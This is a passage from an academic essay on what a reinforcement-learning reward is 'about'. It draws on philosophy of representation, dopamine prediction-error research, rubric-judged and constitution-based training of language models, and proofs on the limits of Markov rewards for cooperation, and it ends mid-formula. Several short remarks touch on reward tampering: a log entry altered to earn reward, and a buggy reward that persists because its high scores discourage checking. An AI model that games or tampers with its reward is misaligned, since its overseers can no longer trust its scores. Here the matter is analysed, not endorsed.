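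On a third account, **counterfactual dependence**, a reward is about a property if changing only that property would have changed the reward. When both players cooperate, the matching reward and the own-move reward are both 1. If the partner had defected instead, the matching reward would have been 0, but the own-move reward would still have been 1. So the matching reward is about matching and the own-move reward is about the agent's own cooperation, even if no partner defected during training.

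This gives a definite answer where covariation gives none, and anyone with the code can check it in a minute. But it doesn't settle which cause in the chain the reward tracks. The reward depends on the agent's move, but also on the log entry that records the move and the memory that stores the log. If somebody changed the log entry to "cooperated" after a defection, the agent would get the reward for cooperating. Anyone who says that the reward is about the move, and was wrong in this case, needs a reason to choose the move over the log entry, which is a closer cause of the reward.

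**Function.** On a final account, that reason lies in history. The selected-effects theory says that the function of a part of an organism is to do what it was selected for. Butlin describes this as a mainstream view in the philosophy of biology. Because things can fail to perform their functions, the theory seems well suited to explaining how a signal can be wrong.

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander both built theories of representation on functions, but they disagree about the standard example, a frog that snaps at flies. Millikan looks at how the frog uses the signal in its brain, and concludes that the signal represents food, because snapping helps the frog only when there is food in front of it. Neander looks at how the frog produces the signal, and concludes that it represents small, dark, moving things, because the frog's visual system evolved to respond to those. Sober's distinction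 doesn't settle the disagreement, because it rules out only properties that have no causal effect, like the colour of the balls. Both properties have an effect here, since the frog snaps at the fly because it is small and dark, and survives because it is food.

Reward code can also have a history, since teams copy it from one project to the next. Suppose they kept copying the matching reward because it produced cooperative agents. Millikan's reasoning might then imply that the reward is about cooperation, because it helped its users only when cooperation earned the reward. Neander's would imply that it is about matching, because that is what the code responds to. New code that nobody has reused has no history of selection, so the account has to rely on what the team intended.

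Buckner argues that theories that base content on an animal's past evolution or learning face a persistent tension between assigning definite contents and leaving room for error. He would instead base content on the animal's own ability to detect its errors by checking its predictions.

Persistence alone is also not enough to give something a function. Butlin repeats a well-known counterexample in which a leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, though poisoning people is not the leak's function. A bug in a reward function could similarly persist because it produces scores so high that nobody looks for bugs. Nicholas Shea, another philosopher of mind, avoids such cases with a list of processes that do create functions, including natural selection and learning from feedback. In *Naturalising Representational Content* (2013), Shea argues for pluralism,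 the view that what fixes a representation's content can differ from case to case.

### What trained agents have as goals

Shea's inclusion of learning matters for reinforcement learning, because a trained policy has a history of feedback even when its reward function is new. Butlin uses this to distinguish functions from goals. When training preserves features of a network because of their effects, those features gain functions. The image classifier AlexNet has the function of labelling pictures correctly. In Butlin's view it has no goals, because its training feedback depended on whether each label was correct and not on what the label led to next.

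On this account, a system has a goal when it produces outputs because outputs of that type contributed to greater reward over a whole episode. The learning process has to be sensitive to how an action changes later situations. This excludes the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a program repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain payoffs and its choices never change the situation.

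The one-parameter policy that plays single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma is a bandit with two options. It has no goals by Butlin's standard, so it does not aim at cooperation even if it cooperates every time. A policy trained on the repeated game could meet the standard, provided that its partner reacts to earlier moves and the training gives early moves credit for later payoffs. A second network trained to imitate that policy's moves would not meet it, even if it behaved identically, because its own training was not sensitive to what the moves achieve.

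Butlin's account also doesn't settle which property is involved. It links the goal to greater reward, but the goal could be to cooperate, to match or to raise the joint payoff, so Fodor's problem arises again. Butlin adds that he isn't describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind.

### What reward signals represent in brains

Neuroscientists face the question in a form they can partly test, because brains contain something close to a reward signal. Many learning algorithms use a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward that arrives and the reward the learner expected. In the version called temporal-difference learning, the error is

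$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

where V(s) is the total reward the learner expects from the present state and V(s′) is what it expects from the next one. A positive error raises the estimate V(s) and a negative error lowers it.

Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found that dopamine cells in monkeys' brains behave this way. The cells fire in a burst when juice arrives unexpectedly. Once a light or sound regularly comes before the juice, they fire at the signal instead of the juice. If the juice then fails to come, their firing drops at the time it was due.

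Shea (2012), in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, argues that such an error signal represents something about another representation. A 2014 blog post with the same title sets out his reasoning. The signal's descriptive content is that the animal's estimate of the reward for an action differs from the current feedback by a certain amount. Its instructional content is to revise the estimate up or down in proportion to that difference. If an agent expects 0.5 from cooperating and receives 1, the signal of +0.5 represents the estimate as 0.5 too low and carries an instruction for the learning system to raise it.

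On this analysis, the signal is about an estimate of reward, not about juice, and in a trained agent it wouldn't be about cooperation. The blog post adds that whether the predicted quantity is a reward depends on how the algorithm is connected to the world and to the rest of the system, not on anything within the algorithm.

Recent recordings suggest that the dopamine signal may carry information about more than reward. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, measured dopamine release in rats as they learned about both rewards and cues with no value of their own. The release correlated with errors in predicting the neutral cues as well as the rewards. An experiment that uses only rewards cannot separate a signal about reward errors from a signal about prediction errors in general. Similarly, to separate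 cooperation from matching, an experimenter would need a task in which one occurs without the other.

In standard reinforcement learning, the same number is used to train the agent and to define what it is trying to maximize. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, proposes that in people and animals, different things play these two roles. If the signal from food or sex were itself the target, the ideal life would consist of pressing a button that triggers it, and we regard such behaviour as pathological. If the target were instead a learned goal, such as proving a theorem, we would need to explain how people acquire that goal, and the learning process that produced it would already have needed a target.

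His solution is that the mind represents and pursues a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value, and that reward signals are evidence that helps to estimate it. He compares this with sight, where the signal from the retina updates our sense of an object's distance, although that sense is about the distance, not the retina.

A hidden parameter θ determines the basic value of each step, and the agent updates its beliefs about θ after every observation, much as in ordinary statistical inference. Suppose an agent gives equal odds to two hypotheses, that basic value lies in its own cooperation and that it lies in matching its partner's move, and assumes that the reward signal is right 90% of the time. With partners who always cooperate, both hypotheses predict the same signals, so the odds never change. If a single round of mutual defection then earns a reward of 1, the agent raises its probability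 for matching to 0.9, because that reward had a probability of 0.9 under the matching hypothesis and 0.1 under the cooperation hypothesis.

Such an agent can treat the disjunction problem as ordinary uncertainty, keeping both hypotheses open until something distinguishes them. De Font-Reaulx also notes that an agent doesn't have to reason explicitly about θ for the idea to work. Under standard assumptions, temporal-difference learning still arrives at the right values if the signal equals basic value on average. It fails if the signal is systematically misleading, for example if basic value lies in healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar.

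Applying the proposal to a trained policy takes some care, because he offers it as an account of natural minds and defines basic value by its role in motivating the agent, whether or not anything in the world corresponds to it. The one-parameter policy has no internal estimates, so its reward cannot be evidence for or against any. By contrast, an agent that treated its reward as evidence would discount the signal on learning that somebody had tampered with it, as people discount an optical illusion once they know the cause.

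### Which accounts make a testable claim

Frances Egan has objected that Shea's account of content leaves content with nothing to explain, and Shea answers this in his replies to reviewers of *Representation in Cognitive Science*. Someone who holds the first view could similarly object that once we know what the code computes and which situations came up in training, saying "this reward is about cooperation" explains nothing more.

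Shea holds that correct representation helps explain success and misrepresentation helps explain failure. A reward can help explain behavior in a similar way. "The agent defects because its reward counted mutual defection as cooperation" is informative, and it depends on a standard by which the reward was wrong. But whether such a statement makes a prediction depends on what it means for a reward to be "about" something. The table uses the example of the matching reward, named "cooperation" and used only with cooperative partners.

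| Account | What the reward is about | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's intention | Cooperation | Ask the designers to rank outcomes, and compare the reward's ranking |
| Covariation | Cooperation, matching and joint payoff alike | Correlate the logged rewards with each property |
| Counterfactual dependence | Matching | Run the reward code on the outcomes missing from training |
| Function | Depends on why earlier teams kept the code | Look for a record of reuse |
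| Evidence of basic value | Whatever hidden value the agent estimates, if it estimates one | Tell the agent that the signal is faulty, and see whether it discounts it |

Most of these checks concern the reward function or the people who wrote it. Only the last examines the trained agent, and it applies only to agents of a particular kind. The second view also claims that the property affects what training produces.

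When every partner cooperates, the counterfactual account still distinguishes the matching reward from the own-move reward, but the proof behind the renaming argument implies that this difference has no effect on the policy. Covariation during training does affect the policy, but in such a run the reward covaries equally with cooperating and with matching, so the covariation account can't distinguish them. A supporter of the second view can therefore say that the reward's connection with cooperative moves shaped the policy. To say that training responded to cooperation and not to matching, they need a run in which cooperating and matching sometimes require different moves.

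An easy way to design such a run is to have one partner in ten defect and give the policy an input that identifies the defector. The second view predicts that the policy will learn to cooperate with the defector under the own-move reward and to defect under the matching reward, and that swapping the names of the two reward functions will change neither result.

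## Third view: the description has an effect when a judge or the learner reads it

Much current training involves language models, which can read a description of the reward. People who hold the third view say that the description then becomes an input to training, so changing its words can change the policy. They can accept that the renaming argument is valid, but they think its premises are often false.

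A description of the reward can enter training in three ways. A language model may use it to write the reward code, or to label examples that a trainer then fits a reward to. A judge may read it whenever it scores a response. Or the learner may read it, either in its prompt or in documents it saw earlier.

### From text to reward code

In *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), the language model GPT-4 wrote reward functions for simulated robots. Its prompt contained a short task description and the environment's source code, without the reward code. GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate functions, and a standard algorithm trained a policy on each. A fitness function, a numerical measure of success at the task, then scored the policies. The best reward function went back into the prompt with a written summary of how its components had changed during training, and GPT-4 wrote another 16. After five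 rounds, the rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks.

The renaming argument still applies to each training run in this search, because the robot's policy never reads the reward code, but it doesn't apply to the search as a whole. Given a different description, GPT-4 may write a different function and so change the reward values. Names inside the code can matter too, because GPT-4 reads the previous function, including variables such as "rotation_reward", before revising it. A language model could therefore make the same mistake as the colleague who "fixed" the matching reward because its name was "cooperation".

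How much language models rely on names in code seems to depend on the task. *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026) tested whether models could recognise algorithms after random names had replaced the originals. The share of algorithms the models found fell by 4 to 5 percentage points, but a larger share of their identifications were correct, possibly because they no longer saw misleading names. *Generating Planning Feedback for Open-Ended Programming Exercises with LLMs* (2025) reports no significant difference for GPT models that gave feedback on students' programs. Neither study involved reward functions.

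A language model can also label examples instead of writing the whole reward. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) describes a method in which two language models first agree on a short list of measurable features. For pandemic rules, these might include the share of people in a critical condition and the severity of the lockdown. The method then generates pairs of outcomes by choosing values for the features, and a model that has read a description of the goals picks the better outcome in each pair. Finally, the method finds weights for the features that agree with those choices.

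Suppose one outcome has two fewer critical cases per thousand people than the other, but three more weeks of lockdown. Let c be the reward's penalty for each case per thousand and l its penalty for each week. A model that has read "health comes first" would probably choose the outcome with fewer cases, which requires 2c > 3l. After reading "keep businesses open", it might choose the shorter lockdown, which requires 2c < 3l, so the description can affect the relative sizes of the two penalties.

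Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues based their descriptions on a reference reward, then measured how closely each finished reward matched it in ranking 500 sequences of events. A score of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In one task, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, the reference reward put health risks first. When a model wrote the reward directly, the reward scored 0.16 with no description of the goals, 0.27 with a realistic one and 0.21 with a very detailed one. The standard errors were around 0.2, so these differences are not clear evidence that the descriptions helped. But when a model used the same detailed description to label pairs, the score was 0.84. The effect of a description on a reward can therefore depend heavily on the procedure that uses it.

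Neither project tests whether changing the description of a task changes the trained policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared reward functions without training policies on them, because training was too expensive. Ma and colleagues trained many policies but did not compare different descriptions of the same task. Their closest test replaced the automatic summary with people's written comments on how a simulated humanoid ran. Most of the 20 people who compared videos preferred the resulting agent to the one trained on the original best reward, although it ran a little more slowly.

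Supporters of the first view can also point out that the main experiments used a numerical fitness function to select which of GPT-4's rewards to keep. A bad description might produce worse candidate rewards at first but still lead to a good policy if the search discards them.

### From text to score

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained an assistant to be harmless without human labels for harm. They first had a model criticise its own harmful answers according to written principles and rewrite them, then trained a model on the rewritten answers. For the reinforcement learning stage, they sampled two responses to each prompt and had a second model, the feedback model, judge which was better according to one of 16 principles. One principle was to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". They used the feedback model's probabilities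 for the two options as labels to train a preference model, which supplied the reward.

The principles therefore influenced the reinforcement learning run through 182,831 labelled comparisons. Once the preference model was trained, deleting the principles would not have changed any rewards. To test the effect of the principles' wording, an experimenter would have to change it before the comparisons were labelled.

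Bai and colleagues rewrote some of the principles to discourage responses that overreacted or accused the user. They write that this "seemed to improve behavior qualitatively", which is an impression and not a measurement. They also varied the number of principles used to rewrite answers and found no significant effect on how harmless the rewritten answers were.

Later methods keep the judge at work throughout the run, so it reads the words again for every response. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trace these methods back to Constitutional AI. They distinguish a constitution, which applies the same principles to every prompt, from a rubric with criteria for a particular prompt. A common way to turn a rubric into a reward is a weighted average:

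$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j \, J(x, y, t_j)}{\sum_{j} w_j}$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, t is the wording of a criterion and w is its weight. J is the judge's verdict, which is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the judge as receiving the prompt, the response and the criterion in natural language. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this formula with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones.

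Suppose a trainer uses those weights to teach a model to negotiate cooperatively. In one prompt, the model writes for a bakery that shares a van with a florist. On Saturday morning, the bakery needs the van for two hours, and the florist needs it until ten for a wedding. The model might give way: "Keep the van all morning. The wedding matters more. Thank you for telling us." Or it might propose splitting the morning: "You take the van until ten, and we'll take it from ten to twelve."

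| Criterion | Weight | Giving way | Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reply gives up something the bakery needs | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| The reply takes account of the florist's needs | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| The reply thanks the florist | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| **Reward** | | **1.00** | **0.35** |

Now the trainer changes the top criterion to "The reply meets the needs of both businesses". Giving way no longer meets it but sharing does, so the reward falls to 0.50 for giving way and rises to 0.85 for sharing. If the model is initially equally likely to send either reply, the one-parameter policy's average update under the original wording is 0.25 × (1.00 − 0.35), or about 0.16 towards giving way. Under the new wording, it is about 0.09 towards sharing.

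Both versions are reasonable ways to define "cooperative", and the rubric could keep that title. Switching versions makes training reinforce the other reply, even though the replies, the weights, the judge and the update rule stay the same. This assumes the judge applies each criterion as written, which real judges may not do. The renaming argument fails here because the reward values depend on the wording.

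Gunjal and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind. They trained a small language model on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with scoring criteria written by physicians. When the judge rated responses without a rubric, the trained model scored 23.9%. It scored 32.0% with rubrics that a language model wrote without seeing reference answers, and 35.9% with rubrics written from reference answers. With rubrics written by human experts, it scored 34.8%, and the gap between that and 35.9% could be due to chance. HealthBench also uses checklists, so it may favour models trained to satisfy them. Even so, the runs with rubrics differed only in the text the judge read.

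But the rubric alone doesn't determine the reward. *EvoRS* (2026) shows that different ways of turning judgements into rewards give different scores to the same responses. If the negotiator's trainer rewarded only replies that met every criterion, the original rubric would give 1 for giving way and 0 for sharing. The reworded rubric would give 0 for both, so the model would learn nothing from either reply.

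Some researchers deliberately use the fact that a judge's scores depend on wording. *Open Rubric System* (2026) leaves the judge model unchanged and improves the scoring by having a separate model revise a set of plain-text principles.

### From text to learner

The words can have an effect even when the reward function never receives them. For a language model, according to *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), the policy gradient uses the log-probability of the response given the prompt. If the prompt also contains a description d, the gradient is

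$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, d)}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, d) \,\big]$$

The reward r(x, y) doesn't depend on d, but d affects which responses the model tries and how a given response changes the parameters.

A small change to the one-parameter policy shows how. Add a parameter u that counts only when a certain text is in the prompt, so that with the text the probability of cooperating is

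$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z+u)}}$$

If z = 0 and u = 2, the model starts as if it had already learned from ordinary writing to cooperate when a text asks it to. Without the text it cooperates 50% of the time, and a reward of 1 for cooperating raises z by 0.5. With the text it cooperates 88% of the time, so the same reward raises z and u by only 0.12 each. When both models are then tested without the text, the one trained without it cooperates 62% of the time and the one trained with it 53%.

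Further training doesn't remove the difference. Suppose each run continues until the model cooperates 99% of the time on its own training prompt. The model trained without the text ends with z at about 4.6, and the model trained with it ends with z at about 1.3. On a prompt without the text, they cooperate 99% and 79% of the time, respectively. Inoculation prompting, which means requesting an unwanted trait during training so that it is weaker afterwards, may work partly this way.

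In this example, the reward code returns the same number for the same move in both runs. The renaming argument still fails, because the update also depends on the prompt, which contains the description.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RubricOpt*, measured this kind of effect in real language models. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses by making the preferred one more probable relative to the other. It needs no separate reward function, but the text enters through the same kind of log-probability. Chen and colleagues kept the pairs, the labels and the training objective fixed, and put a rubric in the prompt during part of the training. For one pair, with preferred response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, the gradient of the loss is

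$$g_d = -\kappa_d \,\big[\, s_d(y^+) - s_d(y^-) \,\big]$$

Here s is the gradient of the response's average log-probability per token, and κ is a weight that grows when the model does badly on the pair. Both depend on the text d. On 7,253 pairs, with the model's parameters held fixed, the gradients with and without the rubric had cosine similarities of 0.74 to 0.79, so the rubric turned the gradient by about 40 degrees.

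Training with the rubric also changed how the models behaved once it was removed. On BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems, Qwen3-8B scored 48.26% after training with the rubric and 38.66% after ordinary DPO. For Mistral-7B, however, training with the rubric lowered the score from 40.40% to 32.45%, even though valid reasoning was one of the rubric's criteria. The rubric's wording evidently does not simply push each model towards what it describes.

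A description can also reach the learner before reinforcement learning begins, for example if developers train the model on documents about how it should behave. The words can then have an effect even if the prompt doesn't contain them, because they have already changed the starting weights. The renaming argument assumes that these weights are the same in both runs.

### Whether the words act through their meaning

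Supporters of the first view can accept most of this. A judge with a rubric is still a function that returns numbers, and under the renaming argument, any function that returns the same numbers in training could replace it. An experimenter could log the judge's scores during one run, then repeat the run with the same random draws, using the logged scores as rewards. The second run would produce the same policy without a judge or rubric. In that sense, the rubric affected the policy only through the numbers, as did the task descriptions that GPT-4 turned into code.

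That reply doesn't work when the learner reads the text, because the text can then change the policy even if the reward for every response stays the same. Defenders of the first view then have to give up the claim that only the computed number has an effect. They can still make the weaker claim that the text is one more physical input, which the network converts from tokens into numbers and processes like the rest of the prompt. The string may have an effect without its meaning having one, just as a soprano's singing can shatter a glass whatever her words mean.

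There is some evidence that features of a rubric other than its meaning matter. Shan and Shao note that a rubric's wording, its formatting and the form of answer it requires can all affect a judge's scores. Reformatting a rubric doesn't change its meaning, so any effect must come from something else. Similarly, if a rubric turns the gradient by 40 degrees, its meaning may not be the cause, since an irrelevant text of the same length would presumably turn the gradient somewhat too.

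Other evidence suggests that meaning, or something close to it, does matter. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Wang and colleagues that misleading variable names hurt models' analysis of code more than random strings did. Both replace the helpful names, but the misleading ones also suggest something false.

Chen and colleagues tried a similar comparison in training. In a 150-step pilot, they trained one model with a criterion about reasoning and another with a criterion of nearly equal length about clarity, using the same training pairs. They then gave each model four attempts at each problem in a set of long reasoning problems, with neither criterion in the prompt. The model trained with the reasoning criterion solved 70.8%, and the one trained with the clarity criterion solved 68.6%. Only the reasoning model solved 17 of the problems, and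 only the clarity model solved 6 others. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. But ordinary DPO also reached 70.8%, so the reasoning criterion didn't improve on having no criterion.

They also tested a much smaller change, adding seven words about factual claims to the rubric. Starting from the same trained model, they continued training with either the old rubric or the new one. The new rubric raised the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 6.419 to 6.825 but made almost no difference on two other tests. These mixed results don't show whether the meaning of the added words caused the gain.

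An experimenter could separate the effect of a description's meaning from the effect of its other features by adapting the method of *When Names Disappear* (2025). The paper keeps a program's behaviour fixed while replacing its names with neutral placeholders, terms from an unrelated field, or misleading names such as "compute_max" for a function that adds numbers. The experimenter could similarly compare the original description in a training prompt or rubric with paraphrases, a translation, an unrelated text of the same length, and a version in which one added "not" reverses the meaning.

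If the words act through their meaning, the paraphrases and the translation should produce much the same policy as the original, and the added "not" should produce a different one. By Yablo's standard, the meaning would then be the more proportional cause, even though particular tokens went into every update. If the paraphrases produce policies as different from the original's as the unrelated text does, a proponent of the first view can treat the description as just another string. Experiments are needed to find out which result occurs, because the renaming argument doesn't settle it.

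## Whether cooperation can be written as a reward at all

On the second view, training responds to the property that a reward tracks, so a reward is "for cooperation" only if it tracks cooperation. Such a reward may be hard to find or may be impossible, depending on what people mean by "cooperation" and on how much a number given after each move can represent.

### What the word covers

*Cooperation as a Black Box* (Nandi and Eliott, 2025) reviews how researchers who build multi-agent systems use the term "cooperation." Some call agents cooperative when they all receive the same payoff. Others mean that the agents share information or learned policies, that they enter a relationship voluntarily, or just that they coordinate without being opponents. The review quotes one definition of coordination as managing activities that depend on one another.

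Suppose several robots harvest a field, each following a fixed path that keeps it clear of the others. They look cooperative because they are bringing in the same crop. Nandi and Eliott suggest that this may only be coordination, since no robot adapts to another or changes its plan for a shared goal. Some researchers would judge whether agents are cooperating by what they intend or how they are built, and others by the outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, people say that even a fixed rule "cooperates".

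Nandi and Eliott also separate strategic cooperation, which benefits everyone involved, from sacrificial cooperation, in which an agent gives something up with no assurance of a return. They don't choose between these meanings, but they complain that designers rarely choose one, so the concept changes when they turn it into code, and observers then credit the system with moral qualities that nobody built in.

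The meanings of "cooperation" can conflict within a single game. In *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024) used a game in which two players start with four coins each and can "cooperate" by putting them into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by a factor f and splits it equally. Whatever the partner does, contributing changes the player's own payoff by 2f − 4 and the partner's by 2f.

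| f | Effect on contributor | Effect on partner | Effect on joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −3 | +1 | −2 |
| 1.5 | −1 | +3 | +2 |
| 3.5 | +3 | +7 | +10 |

A reward for contributing favours contributing in every row, but a reward for joint payoff favours keeping the coins when f is 0.5. Someone who thinks cooperation requires a sacrifice would not count the bottom row as cooperation, because contributing is also the selfish choice there. No reward can fit all three definitions of cooperation.

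Reciprocity adds a further complication. Orzan and colleagues gave their agents reputations, and a player earned a good one by cooperating with partners of good reputation and defecting against partners of bad reputation. Under this rule, whether a move is right depends on what the partner did earlier.

### Single moves and whole policies

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) write in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* that "cooperativeness is a property that applies to policies, not elementary actions." In the games they studied, agents move around a grid for a thousand steps. A single step to the left is neither cooperation nor defection, though it may be part of a cooperative or defecting policy.

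Even where the moves have names, two policies can make the same moves and differ in how cooperative they are. Tit-for-tat cooperates at first and then copies its partner's last move. With a partner who always cooperates, it plays exactly as an unconditional cooperator would, but only tit-for-tat would defect if the partner did.

A standard reward, called a Markov reward, depends only on the current state and action, and sometimes on the next state. If cooperation is a property of whole policies, we have to show that a sum of single-step rewards can express it.

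### What step-by-step rewards can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three kinds of task that a designer might want to convey to a learner through a reward, and proved that each kind includes tasks no Markov reward can express. The designer might specify a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies from better to worse, or an ordering of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if each of them earns the highest possible expected return and every other policy earns less. It expresses an ordering if the returns fall in the same order.

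Their main counterexample has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that take each action in exactly one state. The bakery and the florist who share a van face a choice with this structure. Suppose the states are Monday and Tuesday, and on each day the bakery's agent decides whether to take the van. Taking it on only one of the two days is fair, and it doesn't matter which.

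Let m₁ be the reward for taking the van on Monday and m₀ the reward for leaving it, with t₁ and t₀ for Tuesday and a discount γ. Then

$$\underbrace{(m_1+\gamma t_0)}_{\text{Monday only}}+\underbrace{(m_0+\gamma t_1)}_{\text{Tuesday only}}=\underbrace{(m_1+\gamma t_1)}_{\text{both days}}+\underbrace{(m_0+\gamma t_0)}_{\text{neither day}}$$

If both fair policies scored higher than both unfair ones, the left side would be larger than the right. This can't happen, whatever numbers the designer picks, because the two sides contain the same four terms. Rewarding the agent for taking the van on Monday and for leaving it on Tuesday makes one fair policy the best, but it gives the other a score of zero, which is lower than the score for taking the van on both days.

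A task can be hard to express as a reward when more than one pattern of behavior is acceptable. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that for any single deterministic policy, some reward makes that policy optimal. "Cooperate on every move" is therefore easy to express, and the own-move reward does it. Conventions are harder to express. Another of Abel and colleagues' inexpressible tasks is to keep moving in the same direction across a grid, where any direction is acceptable. Coordination is often like this, as when drivers must all keep to the same side of the road but either side would work.

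These failures also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and failures became more common as the acceptable policies grew less alike. The paper also gives an efficient procedure that either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. A designer who knows a small environment completely can therefore determine whether a reward can express cooperation in it, once she has listed the policies she would accept.

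That answer may not carry over to other environments. Abel and colleagues also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. This poses a difficulty for a concept like cooperation, which people apply to things as different as vans, harvests and road junctions.

Fairness can also be impossible to express as a single reward, for a different reason. Skalse and Abate proved that if a designer combines several rewards into a ranking of policies, a single Markov reward can reproduce that ranking only if the ranking corresponds to a weighted sum of those rewards. Suppose an agent has one apple to give to either of two players, and the designer ranks policies by the smaller of the two players' expected shares. Always giving the apple to the same player scores 0, and tossing a coin scores 0.5. But under any single reward,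 the value of the coin toss is the average of the values of the two gifts, so it can't be higher than both. If the reward values the two gifts equally, the coin toss only ties with them.

Keeping several rewards separate is one way around both problems. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that a reward with several components can characterize any set of deterministic policies. For the van, one component could count the days the agent takes it and another the days it doesn't, with a minimum of one day for each. However, the policy-gradient update multiplies a direction by a single number, so this solution needs a different training method.

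### What could have happened

Skalse and Abate call a task modal when its instruction concerns what is possible. Their example is "you should always be *able* to return to the start state", which an agent can obey without ever going back. A cooperative version might be never to leave a partner without a way to feed itself, even when the partner isn't hungry.

To score a modal task directly, the reward function needs a third input:

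$$R^{\Diamond}(s, a, \tau)$$

Here τ is the rule that gives the probability of each next state, and so determines which states anyone can still reach. Skalse and Abate proved that in any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks the policies the same way as a reward that depends on τ. A designer could work out every state in which the partner is stuck and attach a penalty to each. But no ordinary reward gives the right ranking in every environment, unless the dependence on τ makes no real difference. For example, if somebody opens a second source of food, the list of penalized states is out of date.

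So the reward can track the modal property, what the partner can do, throughout training even though the code only checks a list of states. The reward would be about the listed states under the counterfactual test for what a reward is about, because opening a new food source would change the modal property without changing the reward.

What tit-for-tat would do after a defection is a fact about the policy, not the environment. In Abel and colleagues' simplest counterexample, two policies differ only in a state that play never reaches, so every reward gives them the same return. Likewise, if the partner always cooperates, no reward can favour tit-for-tat over unconditional cooperation, or the reverse.

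### What memory repairs

The proofs depend on what the state contains. If Tuesday's state records what the agent did on Monday, a reward of 1 for doing the opposite on Tuesday solves the van problem. Both fair patterns are then worth γ and both unfair ones are worth 0. Abel and colleagues accept that rewards based on history could express more, but warn that the number of possible histories grows quickly with their length, which makes learning harder.

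The agent needs memory as well. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, point out that a policy can't reciprocate a partner's past cooperation unless it has some record of it. In the two games they used, the screen did not show the partner's past behaviour, so an agent without memory could not sustain cooperation.

Memory makes reciprocity possible but doesn't guarantee it. If both players always defect, neither gains by changing strategy alone, however much they remember. Agents that train together on their own payoffs can get stuck in mutual defection. Lerer and Peysakhovich found that even in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with memory of one round, an even simpler setting, mutual defection could attract learners more strongly than the policies that sustain cooperation.

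Memory also does not help with situations that never arise. Grim Trigger is a policy that cooperates until its partner defects and then defects for good. Two Grim Trigger players never defect against each other, so they earn exactly what two unconditional cooperators earn. To reward one of these policies over the other, the designer must include partners who sometimes defect and decide which response to a defection counts as cooperative.

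### Rewards for social dilemmas

Researchers have meanwhile trained many agents in social dilemmas, where individual and joint interest conflict, using rewards that each capture some part of cooperation. The plainest is the shared payoff, which gives each player

$$R = R_1 + R_2$$

A reward equal to the sum of all players' payoffs does not depend on how that sum is divided. Lerer and Peysakhovich define cooperative policies as those that maximize this sum, but acknowledge that people also care about who gets what. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent with this reward learns to cooperate even with a defector, so it keeps getting 0 while its partner gets 5.

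Training both players on the sum of their rewards is equivalent to having one controller move them both. This simplifies learning, but it leaves neither player with an interest of its own to give up, so cooperation in the sacrificial sense is impossible. In larger groups, agents that share a reward also receive credit for work they didn't do. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, mention the resulting "lazy agent" problem as a reason to look for alternatives to a shared reward.

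Lerer and Peysakhovich wanted agents that reciprocate, and they got them without writing a reward for reciprocity. They trained one pair of policies on the sum and another pair on selfish payoffs, then wrote a rule for switching between them. After each move by the partner, the agent estimates

$$d = Q_2(s, \pi_1^C(s), a_2) - Q_2(s, \pi_1^C(s), \pi_2^C(s))$$

Q₂ is the partner's expected total payoff and π^C is the cooperative policy, so d is what the partner gained by departing from that policy. If d is positive, the agent plays the selfish policy until the partner has lost more than d, then returns to cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma, the partner gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator and loses 2 in each round of mutual defection. Without discounting, one round of punishment would only cancel the gain, so the agent needs two. Because punishment depends on the partner's gain, the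 agent doesn't punish a partner who cooperates in an unfamiliar way.

This agent reciprocates because of a rule that the researchers wrote by hand, not because a reward taught it to.

Hughes and colleagues instead built a social preference into the reward itself. They started from inequity aversion, a model of human behaviour by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which a player with payoff r receives

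$$U = r - \alpha E - \beta G$$

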